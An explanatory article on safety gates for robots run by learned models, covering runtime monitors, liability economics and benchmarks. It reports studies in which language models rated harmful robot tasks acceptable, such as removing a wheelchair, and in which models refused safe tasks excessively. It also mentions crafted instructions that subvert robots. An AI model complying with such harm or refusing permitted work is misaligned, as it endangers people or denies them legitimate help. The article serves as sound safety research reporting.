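# Safety before deployment in AI-enabled robotics: the arguments, the evidence and the rules

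## What does it mean to make safety a condition of deployment?

For decades, engineers programmed robots' movements in advance, one task at a time. Since late 2023, a growing number of developers have instead used a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into the robot's actions. Engineers can't tell from such a model's code what the robot will do in a particular room. Governments, makers and buyers therefore have to decide whether to keep these robots out of real-world use until someone has shown that they are safe, or to deploy them early and let makers correct faults from experience.

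In this debate, deployment means using a robot around people who are not part of the developer's test team. This includes a trial on a working hospital ward but not one in a mock ward at the developer's own site. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from its risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. A heavy robot arm is the same hazard in an empty hall as in a crowded one, but the risk is higher in the crowded hall.

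### The fenced industrial robot

Factories and other workplaces had more than two million robots by the end of 2018, and most robot safety practice developed around them. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes this practice in a technical manual for its inspectors. A typical industrial robot has an arm, a tool such as a gripper or welding torch, a controller, and a handheld control that a programmer uses to teach the arm its task. During teaching, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a three-position switch in its middle position. After the programmer leaves, the robot repeats the program at working speed behind a fence. If someone enters, an interlocked gate, a light curtain or a pressure-sensitive mat brings the robot to a safe state.

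The interlock is a safety function, a part of the system meant to prevent or limit harm. An emergency stop is another. Engineers design and test these parts to stricter requirements than the rest of the control system.

Some industrial robots work without a fence. A scanner may slow the arm as a worker approaches and stop it before contact, or the robot may move with so little force that a bump causes no injury. For force-limited robots, the integrator (the company that fits the robot to a particular job) measures the pressure of each expected contact and compares it with a published limit for the part of the body touched.

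The US industrial standard calls for a documented risk assessment of every application before start-up. A team lists the tasks, the hazards in each task and the measures that will reduce the risk. Two identical robots in one plant need separate assessments, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

### What a learned policy changes

According to OSHA, a robot's movement is predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant. A fence helps to keep them constant, but nobody can keep a kitchen, a pavement or a hospital ward constant. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition and added cybersecurity requirements. The scope of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), still excludes healthcare robots, service robots that the public can reach, and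 household products.

Developers cannot inspect a learned policy's movements beforehand because of how they build it. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes one popular method. Developers take a model that already handles images and text, reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to stand for movements, and train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control until it produces the right movements for a given camera image and instruction. The resulting model can control a generalist robot, one that takes open-ended instructions and acts on them in varied surroundings. But the program has no line for "go round the patient" that developers could check. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the available tools for mathematical verification work only on small networks, so developers cannot use them to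 verify the whole model.

The list of hazards also grows. Robotics has traditionally treated safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as being too close to a person or pressing too hard. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) describes harms that this definition misses, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot can hand over the peanuts slowly and within every force limit, and the person can still have an allergic reaction minutes later. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to write out every constraint needed to prevent such harms.

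A generalist robot also has no fixed application. The factory method assesses one robot doing one job in one place, but the owner of a generalist robot creates a new application with each spoken instruction.

Engineers can keep part of the older approach by adding a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the learned policy during use and overrides it near a limit. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the high-performance controller may act only while the monitor confirms that the system is inside a region where safety conditions can be enforced. This works well for speed and distance, which sensors measure directly, but less well when the danger depends on context. A physical filter cannot infer when handing someone a knife is dangerous, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real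 World* (2026) points out, while a model that can reason about the knife cannot enforce limits in real time to prevent a collision.

### The two positions

Safety-first is the position that a robot may be deployed only after specified safety evidence has been accepted. The simplest argument for it is that a robot's mistakes can injure people, often bystanders who never agreed to the risk, and fixing the robot later does not undo the injury. Copies of one model also share its faults, so a defect can be present in thousands of homes before anyone notices it.

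There is also an engineering argument for setting safety requirements before deployment. Sinha and colleagues call it a misconception that developers can address safety after they have built a capable robot, since choices about training data, model design and hardware all affect it. A requirement that the maker knows about from the start can influence those choices, whereas a lawsuit after deployment comes too late to change them. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) recommend mandatory testing and certification, arguing that current robot rules are poorly suited to machines that are highly autonomous and learn continuously.

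Buyers can partly enforce safety themselves by rejecting faulty robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that published robot models typically complete 80–90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and expects the market to deal with failures that frequent, because nobody will keep a robot that breaks crockery every day. Its concern is robots that perform very well in evaluation and then cause unexpected harm. Customers cannot see that fault before buying, which is a good reason for someone else to check for it.

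Under the deployment-first position, a maker may deploy a robot once it judges the robot ready, correcting faults from experience and relying on recalls and liability to handle harm. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) gives the fullest defence of the general idea. Thierer argues that the dividing line in technology policy is "the permission question", which is whether inventors must seek officials' approval before releasing their work. For both physical technologies and software, he argues, the default should be "innovation allowed" and the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants restrictions.

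One argument against delaying a product is that the losses are hard to see, because the people who would have benefited do not know that they lost anything. Thierer's example is the early internet, where officials prohibited commercial use until 1989. They probably could not imagine what they were excluding, and the size of the loss became clear only after the restriction ended. A second argument is that some faults appear only in ordinary use, so more time in the laboratory will not expose them.

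The internet is a weak precedent for robots in one respect, because an operator can stop most of the damage from a bad website by taking it down. In *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, Thierer (2014) would rely on contracts, product liability and the law of torts (civil claims for injury), but would allow restrictions in advance where a thorough benefit-cost analysis documents a clear need.

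The disagreement depends largely on facts about a given robot: how bad and how reversible its likely errors are, how much testing can reveal, and what people lose while they wait. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of engineers at the SAE World Congress, an automotive industry meeting, agreed that nobody can list every scenario in advance. Supporters of safety-first see this as the reason an untested robot is dangerous, while supporters of deployment-first argue that it makes waiting for complete evidence equivalent to never deploying. The panel recommended staged deployment, under the heading "Move Deliberately, But Move".

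An article in Communications of the ACM offers policymakers two options, setting limits in advance or intervening after the fact. Most regimes combine them. Even the rules for fenced industrial robots fall between the two. A risk assessment must exist before start-up, but the integrator writes it and the employer checks the installation. No agency issues a permit, and OSHA lists the industrial robot standards as guidance from the bodies that wrote them. Safety-first requires specified evidence, which can be modest or demanding, but it does not require proof that a robot will never hurt anyone, which would be impossible even for a car or a kitchen knife.

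### Rules before use and remedies after harm

Permits and certification apply before use, while liability (making the responsible party pay for harm) and recalls (the maker withdrawing or repairing products already sold) apply afterwards. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) uses a small mathematical model to show why controls before use and liability afterwards each tend to fall short alone.

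Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)h*.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is everything the firm owns. Suppose a robotics start-up with $10 million in assets could cause $40 million of harm, and victims sue half the time. The firm then weighs an accident as if it cost $5 million, an eighth of the true figure, and spends too little on care.

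Regulation alone also falls short because, in the model, the regulator cannot observe each firm's potential harm, *h*, and so sets a single standard based on the average. Firms with less dangerous products spend too much on care, while those with more dangerous products spend too little. Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability works best, unless the incentive from liability is either complete or very weak. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

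The basic model assumes that each firm knows how much harm it could do. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't, which strengthens the case for rules when firms underestimate the danger. Both versions may apply less well to learned policies, because the firm and the regulator may both be unsure how much harm a new kind of robot could do. That uncertainty is a reason for in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data after deployment, whichever position one starts from.

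A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), adds administrative cost to the comparison and concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. Robots pose both kinds of risk. Everyone present knows the cause when a machine crushes a foot, but if it delivers the wrong drug, the patient may simply get worse and nobody may ever trace the cause.

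### Five choices that define a safety gate

A safety gate is a rule that bars a given use until specified safety evidence has been accepted. Some existing laws contain such gates. Their requirements depend on who decides, what evidence counts, what threshold the evidence must meet, which uses the rule covers, and what happens when the software changes.

Suppose a robot carries medicines around a hospital. It is a waist-high cart with a locked drawer and one arm. A learned policy steers it through the corridors, works the lift buttons and responds to spoken requests from nurses. The robot could knock over a patient on crutches, block a fire door or leave a drawer of painkillers open beside someone who is confused.

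Conformity assessment is the legal term for checking that a product meets safety requirements, and either the manufacturer or an independent body may do it. The manufacturer of a robotic hospital cart knows the machine best but also gains most from its approval. An independent body has less to gain but depends on the manufacturer for much of its information. The hospital knows its own building, including where a corridor narrows to the width of a bed. A sensible rule might have an independent body approve the cart and the hospital approve its routes, provided that someone is also responsible for the cart's safety on those routes.

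Brake tests show how quickly the cart stops once it has detected a person, but not whether it will detect a patient lying on the floor. The maker needs simulations and trials to test that, perhaps including several weeks with a technician walking alongside the cart. Simulations can mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on high-resolution simulated images that fails because the real camera has a lower resolution. An assessor may also examine the maker's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding, recording and reducing risk. A safety case uses this evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

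A safety condition needs a threshold. "Safe" could mean that the cart never presses on a person above a fixed force, that it injures no more people than human porters do, or that serious injuries stay below a stated rate. The number of injuries a rate allows depends on how many carts are in use. If the rule allows one serious injury per million deliveries and each cart makes 200 deliveries a day, a hospital with one cart would expect a serious injury about once in 14 years, but a fleet of 1,000 carts would expect one every five days. A limit on collisions doesn't cover wrong deliveries of medicines, which need a separate threshold.

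Approval normally applies to an operational design domain: the places, speeds, tasks and conditions for which a robot is approved. A hospital cart's domain might cover main corridors and lifts at walking pace, and exclude the children's ward and any evacuation. Tasks matter as much as places. A nurse may ask the cart to steady a patient who is getting out of bed, and the cart's learned policy may well attempt it. If the assessors have not examined that task, the cart must refuse it, and if the refusal depends only on the learned policy, it also needs testing. A narrower domain makes the evidence easier to gather but the robot less useful.

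A factory inspector can check whether anyone has altered a robot's safety settings by comparing their checksum, a short code computed from the settings, with the one on record. A checksum can also show that a learned policy has changed, but not how its behaviour has changed. Suppose the maker retrains the cart's model in its fourth month to cope better with lift doors. The same network steers the cart round patients, and it may now do so differently. The rule could require a full new assessment, which is slow and might delay a safety repair. It could let the maker install updates freely, but then the original approval would soon no longer describe the robot in use. As a middle course, the maker and the assessor could agree in advance which changes need only a fixed set of repeat tests. They could also leave the brakes and the runtime monitor untouched, and try each update on one supervised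 cart before installing it on the others.

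## How do robots run by learned models fail, and what can design prevent?

A robot can hurt someone by moving badly, as when it drives into a person, or by carrying out a bad decision, as when it carefully hands a toddler a hot drink. Engineers have mature methods for preventing collisions but much weaker ones for preventing bad decisions, and learned models now make many of a robot's decisions.

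### Physical and semantic safety

Physical safety, the traditional aim, means avoiding a defined set of dangerous states, such as those in which the robot is moving while a person is within half a metre. Because this example uses only distance and speed, an engineer can calculate which commands would lead to such a state and block them. According to Sinha and colleagues, methods of this kind have given strong assurances for driverless cars, drones, four-legged robots and space robots.

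Semantic safety depends on what objects and situations mean. A robot should not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it, though the same movement is harmless if an adult takes the berry. To forbid this the way one forbids a collision, an engineer would need variables for the recipient's age, the size and firmness of the food, and the chance that the child will eat it. Forbidding a robot to mix bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen, or to leave plastic on a stove, would require different variables. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define one set of states that captures both the physical and the semantic side of a scene as it changes. Some of the relevant facts also lie outside the scene. Switching off a building's electricity, for example, is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

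There is no sharp boundary between the two. How to grip a jar safely depends on its shape, but also on whether somebody has loosened the lid. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe over a mug but dangerous over a hand. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum according to how much context it takes to judge them and how long the harm takes to appear.

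A robot can also make a sound decision and carry it out wrongly. It may correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps but then crush them, or its written reasoning may describe one action while its arm performs another. Anyone who checks only the plan will miss both errors. People can also craft instructions that make these robots break their makers' rules.

### Language models in charge of robots

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a language model makes a robot's decisions. The study, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025, had one part on discrimination and one on harmful instructions. Neither part used a physical robot.

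For the discrimination tests, the researchers used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with a common robotics method. The developer lists the available actions, the model calculates how likely each one is to follow a written prompt, and the robot takes the most likely one. The researchers changed only the description of the person in the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave blind and paralysed people low trust ratings as partners in a manufacturing task. Mistral rated Black and Arab people as higher security risks than British or Japanese people.

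The researchers ran the safety tests on four chatbots available in December 2023. The prompt described a robot that had arms, received an accurate text description of its surroundings and could talk to people. Each chatbot rated a list of tasks. Thirty-one were harmful, and the researchers also classed four of these as impossible, such as separating criminals from other visitors at a door. The list included ordinary jobs, such as making coffee, for comparison. The researchers asked only how difficult each task was in one version of the prompt, and also asked whether it was acceptable in the other. Each chatbot answered each version once.

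| Failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible tasks rated feasible (both versions) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers called a model unsafe after a single failure of any type, and all four were unsafe by this rule. They compare it to aircraft testing, where engineers treat a design as unsafe if a critical part fails in the first few trials. The rule is suited to deciding whether to go ahead, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot would do harm. Refusing a harmless task didn't count as a failure, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

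All four chatbots accepted an instruction to take a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user without permission. The models also recognised the names of crimes better than descriptions of them. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Adding the question about acceptability cut the share of wrong answers from roughly a fifth to an eighth, which suggests that some failures occurred because the models had not been prompted to consider harm.

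In a Carnegie Mellon news release, Lindahl (2025) describes robots failing these tests and reports the researchers' call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. The evidence is narrower than the release implies, because the chatbots rated tasks as feasible without carrying them out, and a real robot may have other safeguards. The chatbots tested are also three years old.

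### Newer tests of semantic safety

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV is a series of semantic safety tests for robots. In the first, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), researchers gave models a scene and an instruction, asked whether following the instruction was desirable, and compared the answers with people's. They also tested whether a "constitution", a written set of rules for the robot, brought the models' answers closer to people's.

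*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of a safety benchmark, based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was 74%. On video, GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks, and Claude was 27% less accurate. In a third test, the models had to point to objects in a picture that met a physical limit, such as a maximum weight for the robot to lift. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

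Jindal and colleagues also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot often needs to react without waiting for a distant data centre. Extra reasoning improved every model's results, but it also takes time.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent results. It tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks, some with a single image and others with a sequence showing a job in progress. For each task, a model had to choose to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure or call for human help. A fully correct answer needed the right choice, the right explanation of the risk and a workable next step. The table gives some of the single-image results.

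| Model | Fully correct | Proceeded when it should have intervened | Held back when it was safe to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 66.1% | 1.5% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 19.6% | 51.1% | 26.1% |

The six proprietary models approved fewer than 1% of the plainly harmful goals in the single-image tasks, a large improvement on the chatbots of 2023. Their usual error is now excessive caution. The last column counts an unnecessary precaution the same as a refusal, so some of this caution is mild. The small models built for robots, at the bottom of the table, went ahead in more than half of the situations that called for intervention.

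Cui and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B, on safety examples. Its fully correct answers on the sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it no longer proceeded when it should have intervened. But it held back in 71.9% of the safe cases, up from 47.4%. Even a fully correct answer may omit precautions, because the scoring requires only half of those in the reference answer.

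These tests measure decisions about generated images, which is easier than acting in a real kitchen. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, similarly points out that resetting a simulated robot after a failure does not show that a real one could recover.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, plans a robot's tasks and passes each step to a separate model that controls the movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a third test for this arrangement, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe steps and asks for human help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's review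 of the release, gives Google's scores as 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre. The previous version, about four months older, scored 47.2% and 51.1%.

That is fast progress, but a system that gets one proximity test in 14 wrong cannot be the only thing that stops a humanoid from striking someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the equivalent feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the models for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as an example, which would rule out putting the model in charge of a hospital's medicine cart.

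### Limiting what the robot can do

A designer who cannot trust the learned policy can start by limiting the damage that any command could cause. A moving robot's energy is *½mv²*, where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 30 joules. Halving its speed cuts that to 7.5 joules, while halving its mass cuts it only to 15. Soft coverings spread the force of an impact, and weaker motors limit how hard the robot can press someone against a wall. These limits hold whatever the policy does, but they also make the robot less useful, since one too weak to hurt anyone could not lift a patient. Limiting force also does not prevent injuries such as burns from spilled coffee.

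The next step is a safety controller independent of the learned policy. It runs on its own computer, reads its own sensors and directly controls the brakes. The policy can't change the controller's settings. The controller's program is short enough for engineers to review line by line, and if a sensor stops responding, the controller stops the robot, as it would if someone were in the way. Retraining the policy does not alter the controller, so the maker does not have to rebuild it after every update.

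A runtime monitor gives the policy more freedom than a fixed speed limit does. It allows each movement as long as a simple fallback, such as braking, could still prevent harm afterwards.

### A worked example of a robot braking

A control barrier function turns this idea into a test that a computer can apply to every command. Let *x* be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and let *u* be the command to its motors. The state changes according to

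*dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u*,

where *f* describes the motion without a command and *g* the effect of the command. The engineer chooses a function *h(x)* that measures the safety margin. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. The monitor allows a command only if

*∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))*.

The left side is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. The function *α* on the right is zero when the margin is zero and rises as the margin grows. The robot may use up its margin, but it must do so more slowly as the margin shrinks, and the margin may not go below zero. If the policy's command fails the test, the monitor sends the closest command that passes.

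Suppose a robot is rolling straight towards a person who is standing still. The distance between them is *d* metres, the robot's speed is *v* and the command *u* is its acceleration. Its brakes can slow it by up to 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²), and it must stop at least half a metre from the person. The obvious margin, *d − 0.5*, does not work, because a robot 0.6 metres away and moving at 1 metre per second would count as safe even though it could no longer stop in time. The margin has to include the braking distance:

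*h = d − 0.5 − v²/4*.

With *α(h) = h*, where the margin may shrink each second by at most its current size, the condition becomes

*u ≤ 2(h/v − 1)*.

At 1 metre per second and a distance of 2 metres, *h* is 1.25 and the limit on *u* is 0.5, so the robot may speed up gently. At 1.75 metres it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 1.25 metres it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. If the policy outputs a command to accelerate there, the monitor brakes instead. At 0.75 metres the margin is zero and the robot must brake fully, which stops it half a metre from the person. Full braking passes the test whenever the margin is zero or more, so the monitor always has a safe command.

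The calculation does not depend on how the policy works, even if the policy is a network with billions of parameters. The guarantee holds whatever action the policy proposes, provided that the robot and the person behave as the equations assume.

### When the guarantee fails

Now suppose that the sensors and computer take 0.3 seconds to react, and that a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s². The robot is 0.75 metres from the person when the monitor triggers full braking. It rolls 0.3 metres before the brakes act and then needs another 0.5 metres to stop, but only 0.45 metres remain. It hits the person at about 0.3 metres per second, although the monitor has applied its rule correctly.

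The engineer can extend the guarantee to cover the delay, the wet floor and a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. To stop half a metre short, the robot would then have to start braking 3.25 metres away instead of 0.75. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second reduces the distance to about 1.4 metres. Either way, the robot would do less work because it would spend much of its time waiting in a busy corridor.

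Some hazards never reach the monitor because the robot's sensors don't detect them. A laser scanner that sweeps at knee height may pass over someone lying on the floor. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk. They also warn that planners and controllers that represent the scene differently or work at different speeds can together produce dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, a planner may choose a path from an image taken half a second earlier, before a child moved. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robot systems, lists one partial remedy, which is to give the policy a prediction of what the robot's state will be when its command takes effect.

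The fallback can also be dangerous. Cutting the power to a wheeled cart lets spring-loaded brakes stop it, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, so an emergency stop could drop the robot on the person the stop was meant to protect. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass falls 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, more than 15 times its kinetic energy when walking at 1 metre per second.

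A safer fallback for a humanoid is to step back, crouch or sit down. These actions all need power, working joints and a controller that can keep the robot balanced, possibly while someone is pushing it. The fallback is no longer simple, and if it is a learned policy, it needs the same scrutiny as the policy it replaces. Supporters of deployment-first can fairly object that independent braking, the best-understood part of safety-first design, does not transfer easily to humanoids. Designers can avoid the problem by using wheels and a low, heavy base wherever the job does not need legs.

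A robot can cause harm by standing still, even when it is stable. For example, if it freezes while holding a pan over a lit stove, the kitchen is still unsafe.

### Checking the plan

Braking doesn't help in the blueberry case, so designers also add semantic checks between the planner and the motors. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes several of these checks. One system compares proposed actions with rules about their order, blocks any violation and has the planner try again. Another inspects the details of a pouring command and then checks whether the robot can carry out the movement. Rule checking works for a rule such as "turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen" because a program can test it. For a hazard that nobody has written down, the checker has to be another learned model, with error rates like those Cui and colleagues measured.

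Too much caution is also a safety problem. A robot that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure will also ask when nothing is wrong, and Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. A nurse who has approved 40 harmless requests in a shift may not read the next one carefully.

### Do the layers fail together?

Layered safeguards can prevent accidents even if each layer is imperfect. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Azeem and colleagues use the same comparison to support a stricter rule, under which a system that fails any one assessment counts as unsafe until someone finds and corrects the cause. The two views are compatible, because a maker could rely on overlapping layers once a robot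 is in use and still have to explain every hole that testers find before it is approved.

The benefit of layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan once in every 1,000 tasks, and a checker misses 5% of those plans. A dangerous plan then gets through once in 20,000 tasks. A second checker that also misses 5%, independently of the first, reduces this to once in 400,000. But suppose that in 2% of the dangerous plans the hazard is something the robot's camera cannot detect, such as a glass door. If every checker relies on that camera, a dangerous plan will get through at least once in 50,000 tasks, however many checkers the designer adds.

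Learned models can make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. All four chatbots that Azeem and colleagues tested accepted the instruction about the mobility aid. Jindal and colleagues showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 a picture of an object that would twist out of a simple gripper if lifted off-centre, and all three gave unsafe answers about where to hold it. Buying the planner and checker from different suppliers therefore gives only weak assurance that they won't fail in the same way. A crafted instruction may also mislead both models if both read it.

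Safety layers are more independent when they work in different ways. A pressure-sensitive bumper can detect contact with glass that the camera missed, and a force limit still works when the planner has misinterpreted the request. For semantic hazards, the most reliable option is often to replace the learned model's judgement with a physical check. The medicine cart could keep its drawer locked until a scanner has matched the barcode on the patient's wristband to the prescription. The learned policy would then play no part in deciding who gets the drug, and engineers could test the lock and scanner by ordinary methods. This is practical for one drawer with a known purpose, but not for everything a household robot might pick up.

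## What does waiting for proof of safety cost?

Independent brakes and locked drawers take time to build and test, and nobody benefits from the robot until the maker finishes. Supporters of deploying first think this loss is larger than it looks. They argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths, that makers learn too little until ordinary people use their machines, and that approval rules discourage new firms.

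### Lives lost to delay

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the US research institute RAND, compares future road deaths under three rules, which let companies sell driverless cars only once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the results for 500 scenarios. Introducing driverless cars earlier saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. In one scenario, Americans can buy the cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles by 2060 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, sales don't start until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them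 faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let *D* be the number of people who would die on the roads in a year without driverless cars, *s* the share of miles that these cars drive, and *a* the fraction by which they are safer. The cars then save about

*D × s × a*

lives a year. The United States had about 37,000 road deaths in 2016. Cars that drove 1% of the miles and were 10% safer would have saved 37 of those people, while cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would have saved more than 26,000. The slight advantage at the start contributes almost nothing. Nearly all the gain comes from starting 20 years earlier on the way to better cars and wider use. By the same reasoning, cars 10% worse than people would cost only 37 lives a year at first, and later gains could outweigh that loss many times over.

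This works only if the cars improve and people adopt them. According to the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the model takes the rates of improvement and adoption from its user rather than predicting them. The user also supplies assumptions about how much people will travel and how safe ordinary cars will become. Kalra and Groves found that waiting does little harm only if the cars improve quickly without wide deployment, which they considered implausible. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND states that he had no influence on it.

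American business groups still use the argument. In its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress that driverless cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year and that a patchwork of laws in 34 states was holding them back. The estimate is for "widespread and safe deployment", so it assumes the cars are safe, which is what a safety gate would check.

The RAND comparison has a similar limit. Kalra and Groves compared a low safety threshold with higher ones, but did not examine what happens without any. Even under their permissive rule, someone has to establish that the cars are 10% safer before companies may sell them. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car had reached a given threshold. Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, since a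 public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry.

Driverless-car companies now report fewer severe crashes than human drivers have, but Koopman explains in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* why a fair comparison is difficult. A new car with every safety feature, driving slowly on good roads in fine weather, should have a better safety record than human drivers overall, who include drunk people, teenagers and owners of 20-year-old cars. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company may need years of driving to compare death rates, and a software update can make the earlier record a poor guide to future safety.

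Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman, a safety engineer, imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all those killed are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Few people would call that acceptable. In a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Koopman and Widen therefore require that driverless cars do no more harm overall than human drivers and do not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman adds that people may travel more if travel becomes cheaper. If driverless cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 15% further, deaths would rise by 3.5%.

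The argument that delay endangers lives is good when a robot would take over dangerous work, because people do that work while officials hold the robot back. Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer gave a US House subcommittee examples in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (Fiorillo, 2026). The company's robots investigate improvised bombs and enter confined or toxic spaces, and one that went ahead of police officers was shot several times.

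A home robot is different because *D* is close to zero. Hardly anyone dies while unloading a dishwasher or folding laundry, so a robot that does these chores can save few lives, and it brings a heavy moving machine into a room with children. Waiting mostly loses people time and convenience. A disabled person who could live at home with a robot's help loses much more, though a count of lives saved would not include this loss. However, such help is not among the first uses on offer. Abdullahi reports in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that the humanoid maker 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people but admits that it is still refining such uses.

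### Learning from real use

Kalra and Groves doubted that driverless cars could improve quickly without wide deployment. Robot makers say the same about their own machines. Fiorillo told the subcommittee that data from deployments are the most useful for improving a robot, and that "rapid and broad deployment is key". He calls this a flywheel, in which more robots in use produce more data, makers use the data to build better robots, and more customers buy them.

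He also warned that China is ahead in using it. China's industry ministry has told ten provinces and cities to put humanoids to work in more than 100 kinds of job, aiming for 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. A second government body has directed state-owned companies to open their sites for robot training. Makers of home robots have been open about the mistakes that learning from use involves. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* quotes a message to buyers from Eric Jang of 1X, who called the company's robot early for its time and wrote, "There will be mistakes. We will quickly learn from them".

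Makers can get much of this information with fewer people at risk, and some of it without a robot. According to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, an investor research report, the start-up Sunday has distributed more than 1,000 sensor gloves to over 500 households to record how people do chores. The humanoid maker Figure has partnered with the property company Brookfield to collect first-person video from 100,000 homes. A policy can learn from such recordings what a well-loaded dishwasher looks like, but the recordings can't show what the policy will do wrong, because the people in them don't make the robot's mistakes.

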